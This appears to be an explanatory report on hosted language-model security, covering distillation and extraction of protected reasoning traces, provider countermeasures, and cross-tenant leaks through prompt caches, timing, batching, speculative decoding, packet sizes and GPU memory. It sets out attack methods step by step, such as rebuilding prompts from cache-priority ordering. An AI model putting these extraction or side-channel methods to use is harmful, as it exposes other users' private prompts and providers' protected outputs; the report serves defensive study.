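With $x$ for a prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer and $q$ for the student's probabilities, training minimises

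$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to every token the teacher wrote. Developers use the same loss to train language models on ordinary text, so the copier needs no special tools.

A copier who could see the teacher's probability $p$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary would use a fuller loss, the same cross-entropy that works on classifier scores:

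$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln q(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the answer so far is "The house is", and the teacher picks "large" as the next token. Training then moves the student's logits in proportion to the numbers in the last two columns.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Adjustment from text | Adjustment from full probabilities |
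|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| big | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| huge | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Training on the text makes the student less likely to write "big", although the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student does. If the teacher continued the same sentence many times, it would sometimes write "big", and the average adjustment would match the last column. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities but with more noise, which the copier offsets by making more queries. Text also works when the teacher and student divide words into different tokens, which makes their lists of probabilities hard to compare.

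Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, estimates in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a training set for distillation has had around a million prompts with high-quality answers. He adds that good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

### Grading answers and setting exercises

A copier can also use a hosted model during reinforcement learning, in which the copier's own model, the student, attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When a program can't check the answer, as with an essay, the copier can send the student's attempt to the hosted model with a marking scheme and use the mark as the reward. The service has to return only a number for the student to learn from the hosted model's judgement, without imitating its writing.

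Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported this use of Claude as a grader in a campaign of over 150,000 exchanges that it attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert doubts that it made much difference, because such graders are unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use at the necessary scale. Even if every exchange was for grading, 150,000 would cover only one round of fewer than 10,000 questions if the student model made 16 attempts at each. Lambert thinks the samples more likely went into a small experiment or helped to start an internal model. A copier that trained its own grader on Claude's marks could keep grading without paying for more queries.

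A hosted model can also write exercises, such as a programming task with automatic tests that check whether a solution works. The copier can then train the student on them repeatedly without querying the service again. Lambert says that prompts with carefully designed environments, the software in which a model attempts a task, are especially hard to get, so a model that writes good ones could save a copier a lot of work.

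### Style or ability?

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues argued that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability. Human raters liked these models' answers, but the models improved little on tasks that their training data barely covered.

ChatGPT did not write separate reasoning traces at that time. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to solve the next one. A reasoning trace shows the method, including checks and corrections, and each token adds a term to the training loss. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists copying reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

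Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much student models gain from a teacher's reasoning. They trained a range of open models on mathematics problems, using distillation, reinforcement learning or one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but combining the two worked best.

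They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $a$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-a)^k$$

A student that solves a problem only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then reward the successful attempt and make success more common, but it has nothing to reward if the student never succeeds. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation, which trains the student on copied reasoning, did more than reinforcement learning to raise pass@k (the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts) for large $k$, while reinforcement learning did more to raise accuracy on a single attempt.

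A student may look like a poor copy immediately after distillation and still be a much better starting point for reinforcement learning, which helps to reconcile the newer results with those of 2023. However, the evidence comes from small models, because Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to combine the two methods only on students with up to three billion parameters.

Lambert also sees distillation mainly as a way to start a model off, especially in subjects where it is weak, but he thinks its contribution is shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He adds that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the most capable ones, which open projects have struggled to use in their training recipes.

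### The argument over Kimi K3

In July 2026 distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Information, it ranked above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a leading coding leaderboard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Asia Times reported that the US government was threatening sanctions.

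Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also criticised the government for making the accusation without evidence.

Xian argues strongly against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but the argument doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Fable 5 first launched in June and returned to general access on 1 July, so someone could have collected answers before 1 July. A copier could also add them to a nearly finished model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, because training on a teacher's answers normally comes early in the process that turns a raw model into a useful one, and a great deal of filtering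 and reinforcement learning follows. He thinks it could help later models.

The dates do not rule out that Moonshot copied older Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, by which he may have meant deliberate marks or only familiar phrases. Lambert notes that some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which he attributes to training on Claude's text. That would be evidence of copying, but a model can learn to call itself Claude without gaining much of Claude's ability.

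Moonshot's business head, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 came from distillation and credited the company's own technical advances. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the leaderboard company Arena, said K3 challenged the view that Chinese open models were advancing only by learning from American ones. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and the researcher Florian Brand discussed other explanations, including more computing power, lower costs and teams that concentrate on a single model. On the public evidence, copying Fable 5 cannot explain most of K3's ability, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of that ability came from earlier American models.

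American companies also train on text from Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the later stage of training its own model, Inkling, and disclosed this at launch. Lambert argues that strong open models make it harder to infer from a student model's ability that it copied Claude or GPT.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

To measure what a copier gains from seeing exact reasoning, OpenAI trained the same base model on either a teacher model's full reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that customers can see. The models trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, according to the Chinese technology report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026). O'Shei (2026) adds in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that they did better after a light round of reinforcement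 learning.

OpenAI presents this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A student model can learn to attack computer systems from its teacher's reasoning without acquiring the teacher's safeguards against helping criminals. Anthropic gives the same reason for protecting Claude's reasoning. Traces can also contain private information. Javaheri and colleagues note that showing summaries instead reportedly stops models from leaking memorised passwords and access keys.

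O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works through a long task by itself, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning. A customer who can't read the reasoning may discover the mistake only after the model has deleted a file or sent a payment.

In 2026, outsiders recovered encrypted reasoning from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Some were researchers, who reported the weakness to the companies, and others were running a copying operation.

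### The campaign OpenAI stopped in July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an organised attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract protected reasoning. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations.

According to OpenAI figures reported in Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the activity started at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the extraction pattern. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it said it had fully disrupted the operation. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) gives the total as more than 15,000 associated accounts.

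On the two busiest days, each user sent about four of these prompts on average, too few to draw much attention to any one account. The 16,000 prompts are less than 2% of the million or so that Lambert considers typical for a training set. OpenAI's figure covers only those two days and counts prompts rather than successful extractions, so it doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained or whether it improved anyone's model.

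OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Johnson points out that the company published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more details, citing security. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the fault the operators had used. It also warned that other companies' models had the same weakness, and it shared information with groups including the Frontier Model Forum.

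### Anthropic's check on returned reasoning

Anthropic responded with a restriction it calls preserved thinking. The service now checks that the encrypted reasoning a customer sends back comes with the same conversation that produced it, including the earlier messages, the operator's instructions and the list of tools (outside programs that Claude can use). If any of this has changed, the service returns an error.

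Under the account restriction, the service discards reasoning from an unlinked account and answers without it, rather than returning an error. This prevents someone who obtains a leaked transcript from using the reasoning inside it, and stops copiers from moving their collections to new accounts after a ban.

| Claude models | Conversation check applies to | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 | All developer accounts | Yes |
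| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

The conversation check also disrupts programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. The most common reason is probably compaction, in which a developer's software replaces old messages with a summary to keep a long conversation within the model's limits. Programs that insert reminders into earlier instructions or change the available tools partway through a task can also fail. Anthropic offers its own compaction feature and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, but both are in beta.

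Developers who need time to adapt can tell the service to discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error. Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning, which can make it write many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products don't have to change anything. Keeping the conversation unchanged also lets the service reuse more of its prompt cache.

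OpenAI has introduced a similar rule. If a customer edits an earlier message, its service drops the reasoning that followed. It also scans outputs for leaked reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining these safeguards with changes to the model's training and efforts to detect whole campaigns. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting protected reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, as O'Shei reports. The test covered only attacks OpenAI tried, so it does not show how well the model would resist a new one. It also doesn't measure what a copier can learn from the text that customers still receive.

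### Can a provider spoil its answers for copiers?

Some defences let the copier collect answers but are designed to make those answers poor training data. Antidistillation sampling, for example, changes the teacher model's output so that a student model trained on it performs worse at a chosen task. Settings that harm the student more also make the teacher's own answers worse.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on a student with half a billion parameters. They altered the teacher's answers at three strengths, which reduced its performance on the training problems by 10%, 30% and 86%. Immediately after distillation, the defence appeared to work, because students trained on altered answers did worse than one trained on normal answers. The researchers then gave all the students reinforcement learning. Students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with the one trained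 on normal answers and beat a model that had received only reinforcement learning, so the altered answers had still helped the copier.

Reinforcement learning probably undoes the damage because its rewards come from checking the student's solutions, regardless of what the teacher wrote. The strongest setting caused lasting harm, but only because it had badly degraded the teacher. Even a 10% loss of performance would probably be too much for a commercial service to impose on its customers.

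Summaries of a model's reasoning had a similar weakness. Javaheri and colleagues had a small open model write out plausible full reasoning from a stronger model's summaries and final answers, then trained a three-billion-parameter student on these reconstructions. The student at first did worse than one trained on the real traces, but after reinforcement learning the two performed almost equally well on the harder mathematics tests. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The reconstructions also improved a student when the teacher was Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, though the researchers had no full traces from that model for comparison.

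This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that exact traces are more useful than summaries, but the two experiments differed. OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with a much stronger teacher and only light reinforcement learning, and the reports of its work do not mention expanding the summaries first. Exact traces may save a copier effort, or they may contain something about hard security work that a small model cannot reconstruct. Javaheri and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for large models and for tasks other than mathematics.

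Removing more information would make copying harder, but honest users often need it too. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants every step, and so does someone collecting proofs to train a rival model. Withholding answers on a whole subject can make sense when the danger is high enough. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that these safeguards defeated a rival's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills.

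A provider could also alter answers only for suspected copiers, which US security agencies recommend, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The provider could then use alterations strong enough to survive reinforcement learning without making the service worse for everyone else. But it would first have to identify the copiers, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would receive bad answers, perhaps without knowing it. Javaheri and colleagues think judging related queries together is more promising than altering individual answers, although it is hard to tell which queries are related when copiers spread their work over many accounts.

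## What can one tenant learn from another through caches and timing?

Customers who share a hosted language model can learn about each other's prompts without seeing each other's answers. The main cause is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't process the same text twice.

The letters stand for key and value, two lists of numbers that the model calculates for every token at each of its layers. For the token at position $t$ it also calculates a query $q_t$, compares this with the keys $k_i$ of all the tokens so far, and mixes their values $v_i$ accordingly:

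$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key, and the weights $a_{t,i}$ come from the same softmax function that produces confidence scores. The sum stops at position $t$, so a token's key and value depend only on the text up to and including that token. The model can therefore calculate them once and store them.

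A server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, stores the resulting keys and values, and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it uses the stored keys and values to write the rest. With a long prompt, most of the wait for the first token is prefill. A prompt cache keeps the keys and values after the request ends, so if a later prompt opens with the same tokens, the server only has to run prefill on the remainder.

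For example, if one user asks, "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows", and another asks the same about Linux, the server can reuse its work on everything except the last word. If the second user had started with "Suppose" instead of "Imagine", the server could reuse nothing, because every later key and value depends on the first word. The cache takes up about one megabyte per token, according to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), so sharing it between users saves a lot of memory as well as computation.

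A shared cache leaks information between tenants because the service replies measurably faster to input that is already cached. Someone with a copy of a draft merger agreement could send it to the service and time the reply. A fast reply would mean that another customer had recently sent the same document.

### Telling cached from uncached

Suppose the first token takes 300 milliseconds on average when the document is new and 200 when it is cached. Network delays and other customers' work spread both sets of times in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. An attacker who treats any average below 250 milliseconds as a match would get the following results.

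| Independent measurements averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 15.9% |
| 4 | 25 ms | 2.3% |
| 9 | 17 ms | 0.1% |

However, the attacker can rarely take nine independent measurements of one document. The first request caches the document, so the next eight are fast whether or not anyone else sent it. The attacker could wait for the entry to expire, which takes from about five minutes to 24 hours depending on the provider, but the victim would then need to send the document again. An auditor with two accounts avoids the problem by using a new random document for each measurement.

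### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, ran such an audit in September and October 2024. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same ones. To produce a cache hit, a "victim" account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and an "attacker" account then sent another prompt whose first 95% was identical. To produce a miss, the attacker account sent a new prompt. Each request asked for only one token, so the total response time was the time to the first token.

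They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_t\,\big[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big]$$

$F(t)$ is the share of responses that have arrived by time $t$. In the invented example, 84% of cached and 16% of uncached responses arrive within 250 milliseconds, so $D$ is 0.68. Without caching, the two distributions would be identical and $D$ would be close to zero. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests. They set a stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

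Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared a cache across all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. The test can miss a cache, as it did at DeepSeek, where replies included the number of cached tokens but Gu and colleagues could not detect the cache from response times.

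Real response times were sometimes further apart than those in the invented example. In one run of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took 76 to 280. The embeddings in the fast replies also differed slightly from those in the slow ones, perhaps because the cache stored results at lower precision. Most of the repeats were slow, probably because OpenAI spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

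The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. The audit also showed that this model was a decoder, the design that chat models use, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Prompts with the same opening but different endings can share a cache only if the model processes each token without using the text after it, as a decoder does. Separate caches do not hide the design, because a customer can run the same test within one account.

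The audit showed that an attacker could check a guess about a long prompt, but did not show that an attacker could read an unknown prompt. Detection fell towards chance as the matching text got shorter. Gu and colleagues also tried to extend a known opening one token at a time, but could not reliably tell whether the next token was in the cache.

### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Wu and colleagues recovered unknown prompts on their own server by watching the order of replies instead of their speed. The server ran SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, which at the time gave priority to requests with more of their text in the cache.

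Suppose the attacker has worked out that a victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are". The attacker's own language model predicts "a", "an" or "the" as the next word. The attacker sends a batch of dummy requests ending in an unlikely token, such as "Imagine you are %", then the three candidates, then more dummies. The early dummies add their text to the cache and keep the server busy, so the other requests have to queue. If the victim wrote "an", that candidate matches as much cached text as the waiting dummies and keeps its place among them, while "a" and "the" match one token less and drop to the back. If all three candidates drop to the back, the attacker tries other words.

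Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with one graphics processor and one simulated victim. The attacker knew nothing about the prompts in advance.

| Type of prompt | Recovered in full | Recovered in part | Not recovered | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates with blanks to fill in | 56 | 102 | 22 | 4,843 |
| Instructions to play a role | 120 | 33 | 0 | 1,502 |
| Single tasks | 899 | 101 | 0 | 2,183 |

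The reported 95% success rate is an average over the three types and includes partial recoveries. The attack recovered only 31% of the templates in full. The success rate rose to 99% in the more worrying case, where the attacker already knew the template and wanted only the user's details. With one health template, 60 guesses were enough to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height. Rare words were the main obstacle. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

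The attack depends on several conditions that a public service may not meet. The attacker's requests have to reach the processor that holds the victim's cache, and Wu and colleagues did not test this on a commercial cloud. The cache also has to last long enough. In a separate test, the attack recovered less of each prompt once there were more than about 200 simulated users, because their requests filled the memory. The attack also relied on a queueing rule that has since changed. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that a recent version of SGLang takes requests in order of arrival by default, which removes the signal.

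### Separate caches and the alternatives

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. In vLLM, another widely used serving program, the cache stores text in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short code calculated from its tokens and the previous block's label. The operator can add a secret value called a salt to the first label, which changes every later label, so the blocks of two customers with different salts never match. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM introduced this option in version 0.9.

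Researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit survives when caches are separate. Gu and colleagues expected most of it to survive, because strangers seldom send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that separate caches drastically reduce reuse. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the delay and found that the first token took 2.3% to 8.9% longer with a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one. The loss probably depends on the customers. In a collection of ordinary chats, 25% of the text could be reused between users, but in a collection built from standard task prompts the figure was 63%. A company whose staff all use the same instructions loses little reuse if they share one account, but a host of many small applications built on the same public templates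 could lose a lot of it.

*CachePrune* and the selective-sharing paper both propose sharing only text that seems harmless and keeping private text separate. This protects a credit-card number if the filter recognises it, but does not hide whether somebody has sent a document that the filter considers harmless.

Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that a provider cannot safely share its whole cache among customers by delaying each cached reply until it looks uncached. The time saved on one request also shortens the wait for the requests queued behind it. Customers would lose the speed benefit of caching under this approach, though the provider would still save computing.

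Suppose the server processes up to 2,000 tokens in each step. To test whether a 2,000-token document is in the cache, the attacker sends it, followed by an unrelated 1,000-token request, which Sun and Xiao call a listener. If the document is new, it fills the first step and the listener finishes in the second. If it is cached, it needs almost no work and the listener finishes in the first. Even if the provider delays the reply to a cached document, the listener's reply still arrives a step early.

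The full attack surrounds the document with two groups of listeners and counts the steps in which they finish. Sun and Xiao measured its advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. On their own vLLM server, with recorded commercial traffic at up to half of the server's capacity, a single attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The attacker therefore no longer needs the repeated measurements that defeated Gu and colleagues. The attack needs a short gap in other users' traffic, and it can only test a guess, not reveal unknown text. If the provider sends requests to servers at random, the attack covers only the server it reaches.

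Random delays reduce the leak but can slow responses considerably. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the text. They also proved that, under any design, if the provider limits an attacker's advantage to $\varepsilon$, an ordinary customer's benefit from text that $k$ other accounts wrote is at most of the order of $k\varepsilon$. With no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider can keep the saving.

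Commercial services now generally limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. Fireworks, one of the seven services that Gu and colleagues found sharing caches between customers, names timing attacks as a reason. This limit protects customers who have their own accounts. But resellers and application companies often send many users' requests through a single account, and Sun and Xiao have seen resellers merge their clients' identities this way. The provider then treats those users as one customer with one cache. The reseller can fix this by sending a separate salt for each client, if the provider accepts one, but less cached work will be reused.

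Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system* points out that a sharp drop in response time reveals the match. An attacker therefore needs only the meaning of the victim's question, not its exact words. Separate caches are the remedy here too, but each lost match takes more computation because the model has to generate the whole answer again.

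### Mixture-of-experts batching

In most language models, putting two customers' prompts in one batch changes neither answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception. In these models, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them to save computation.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied a version called expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch. An expert has room for

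$$K=\frac{B\,L\,\gamma}{N}$$

tokens, where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $L$ their maximum length, $N$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ the average number of experts per token. With 32 prompts of 40 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma=1$, each expert takes 160 tokens and skips the rest. One customer's tokens can therefore push out another's.

The attacker fills an expert with high-scoring tokens until one place is left and arranges for the victim's next unknown token to compete for it. The attacker also adds a prompt that contains the known part of the victim's message and a guess at that token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have identical scores, and the place goes to whichever comes earlier in the batch. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the output for the attacker's own prompt changes in the way that losing the place would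 cause, the guess is confirmed.

Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, with about 100 queries per token, but each message was a single common English word, spelled out in letters. The attacker had a full copy of the model, chose which prompts went into each batch, and could make the victim's message appear repeatedly. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, with its normal router replaced and some values rounded to create ties. The attacker also had to work out which experts had processed each token. With two layers of eight experts, there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems.

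The surest defence is to stop customers from competing for the same places, for example by applying each expert's limit to each customer separately. That gives up some of the even workload that makes expert-choice routing attractive. Randomising the order of the batch or the experts' capacity would have a smaller drawback and would disrupt this attack, which depends on precise control of both, but Yona and colleagues did not measure either defence.

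### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model or a lookup table guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. A stock phrase such as "as soon as possible" may therefore go out in one packet, while an unusual drug name takes several. An eavesdropper can then see a pattern of packet sizes that depends on the text.

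In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether packet sizes reveal which of 50 questions a user has asked a medical chatbot. They recorded the packet sizes for each question up to 30 times and trained a classifier on the recordings. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, the classifier identified the question in 77.6% of new requests, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 24% with the model's randomness setting at its highest. It also fell when users reworded the questions, to at most 40% in local tests of three other forms of speculative decoding. Real users can ask anything, so these figures apply better to a chatbot that covers only a few topics than to a general assistant.

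REST, a form of speculative decoding, can also leak one tenant's text to another. It takes its guesses from a store of text, which may include other users' past conversations. Tokens that arrive together were guessed correctly from the store, so any customer who can detect them learns that the store contains that phrase. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by asking the model to continue phrases they had already found. A provider can prevent this by storing only public text, but guesses may then be less accurate on the subjects its customers ask about.

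The provider can hide packet sizes completely only by padding every packet to the same length, which in these tests meant sending 230 times as much text data. Adding up to 48 random bytes to each packet multiplied the data by up to 8.7. This reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing on two of the techniques but left it at about 30% on REST. Sending the tokens from 20 passes together needs no extra data, but readers see the answer arrive in bursts, and the attack still identified 52% of questions on REST.

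### What an eavesdropper can infer from encrypted traffic

Ordinary streaming also leaks information, because encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, which leaves differences in length visible. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used these differences to work out the length of each token in an assistant's reply, then trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from the lengths. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), they reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

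Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the sizes and timing of packets, and works even when a service sends several tokens together. An internet provider or a government could carry it out. In the accompanying paper, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested 28 hosted models and measured precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic), averaged over all levels of recall (the share of conversations on the topic that were flagged). For 17 of the models, this average was above 98%. Google's and Amazon's models were less exposed, at 71% to 84%.

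The paper also estimates how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 models, it projects 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. A single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would have lowered the projected precision at 20% recall to at most 19%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they extrapolated from limited data, and they tested only one topic. But they found that the attack improved with more training data, and an internet provider could collect far more than they did.

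The researchers told providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI used the random padding described earlier, and Microsoft and Mistral did much the same. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

| Defence | Average precision before | Average precision after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data in every piece |
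| Sending five tokens together | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to the defences. Grouping five tokens removed most of the risk for most other models. Microsoft considers its own padding enough to end the practical danger, although the score is still 92.9%. About half of the conversations in these tests were on the target topic, which makes high precision easy. An earlier test of the same model without padding scored 93.4%, but its projected precision for a rare topic fell from 100% when the attacker tried to find 5% of the target conversations to 2.3% at 10%. A patient eavesdropper might therefore still identify a few people. Users can avoid most of the leak by turning streaming off, if the service allows it, so that the whole answer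 arrives at once.

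## What can cross between tenants on shared processors and containers?

The attacks on caches and batches need only ordinary queries, but a customer who can run their own program on the provider's machines has more ways to attack other tenants. Many hosting services allow this, because their customers upload models, training scripts or whole applications, which the provider runs alongside those of other customers. The attacks below mainly threaten these platforms, since a service that only answers queries doesn't let users run their own code.

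### What keeps tenants apart

Account permissions determine which customer may read which file, model or log. They work only where software checks them, and they don't control what can pass between two programs running on the same chip.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the machine's files, processes and network. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. A flaw in the kernel, or in the privileged tools that start containers, can let a program escape to the host machine. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who controls everything inside it still has to break through the hypervisor, the program that divides the real machine among the virtual ones.

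Providers can share a graphics processor (GPU) in two ways. Time-slicing gives the whole GPU to each program in turn, commonly for 250 milliseconds. Each tenant's data can stay in memory between turns, so two tenants' data may be next to each other in the same memory chip. Hardware partitioning divides the GPU so that tenants run at the same time on separate parts. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), gives each tenant its own processing units and channels to memory. With time-slicing, busy tenants can use the turns that idle tenants don't need, but a partition goes unused while its tenant is idle.

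| Layer | What it separates | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions | Stored files, models and logs | The machines themselves |
| Container | Files, processes and usually the network | The kernel and the GPU's driver software |
| Virtual machine | Kernels and main memory | The hypervisor and parts of the processor |
| Time-sliced GPU | Turns on the processing units | Memory chips |
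| Partitioned GPU | Processing units and memory channels | The link to the host and some internal circuits |

None of these layers separates queries that one model handles in the same batch. There, customers depend entirely on the serving software.

### Memory left behind

Each processing unit in a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear this memory between programs. An attacker with an account on the same machine could copy what the previous program had left there, using fewer than ten lines of code.

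The attack was tested on a language model with seven billion parameters, running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The GPU leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the spying program ran, adding up to 181 megabytes for each answer the model wrote. The attacker first used these fragments to identify which open model the victim was running. The attacker then looked for the hidden state, the input to the model's final layer, which was small enough to fit in local memory. Anyone can download an open model's final layer, so the attacker multiplied the hidden state by that layer's weights to recover the victim's text. This worked even when the attacker and victim were in different containers, because both used the same GPU.

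The danger to large hosted services was limited. Nvidia, whose GPUs dominate the cloud market, confirmed that its products were not affected, perhaps because researchers had found similar leaks in them years earlier. By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices, while AMD was still considering what to do. Imagination had also released a fix, after Google found that some Imagination GPUs leaked too. Programmers could also protect themselves by overwriting local memory with zeros at the end of each GPU program, but the compiler, which translates the code for the GPU, may remove that step because nothing later in the program uses the zeros.

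### Contention

Even if a GPU clears its memory, one tenant can still learn what another is doing, because two programs that use the same part of a chip slow each other down. Suppose a spying program repeatedly reads a block of memory. Each pass takes 100 microseconds on an otherwise idle GPU and 140 when another tenant's model is also reading memory. If the slow periods come in regular groups of 32, that model may have 32 layers.

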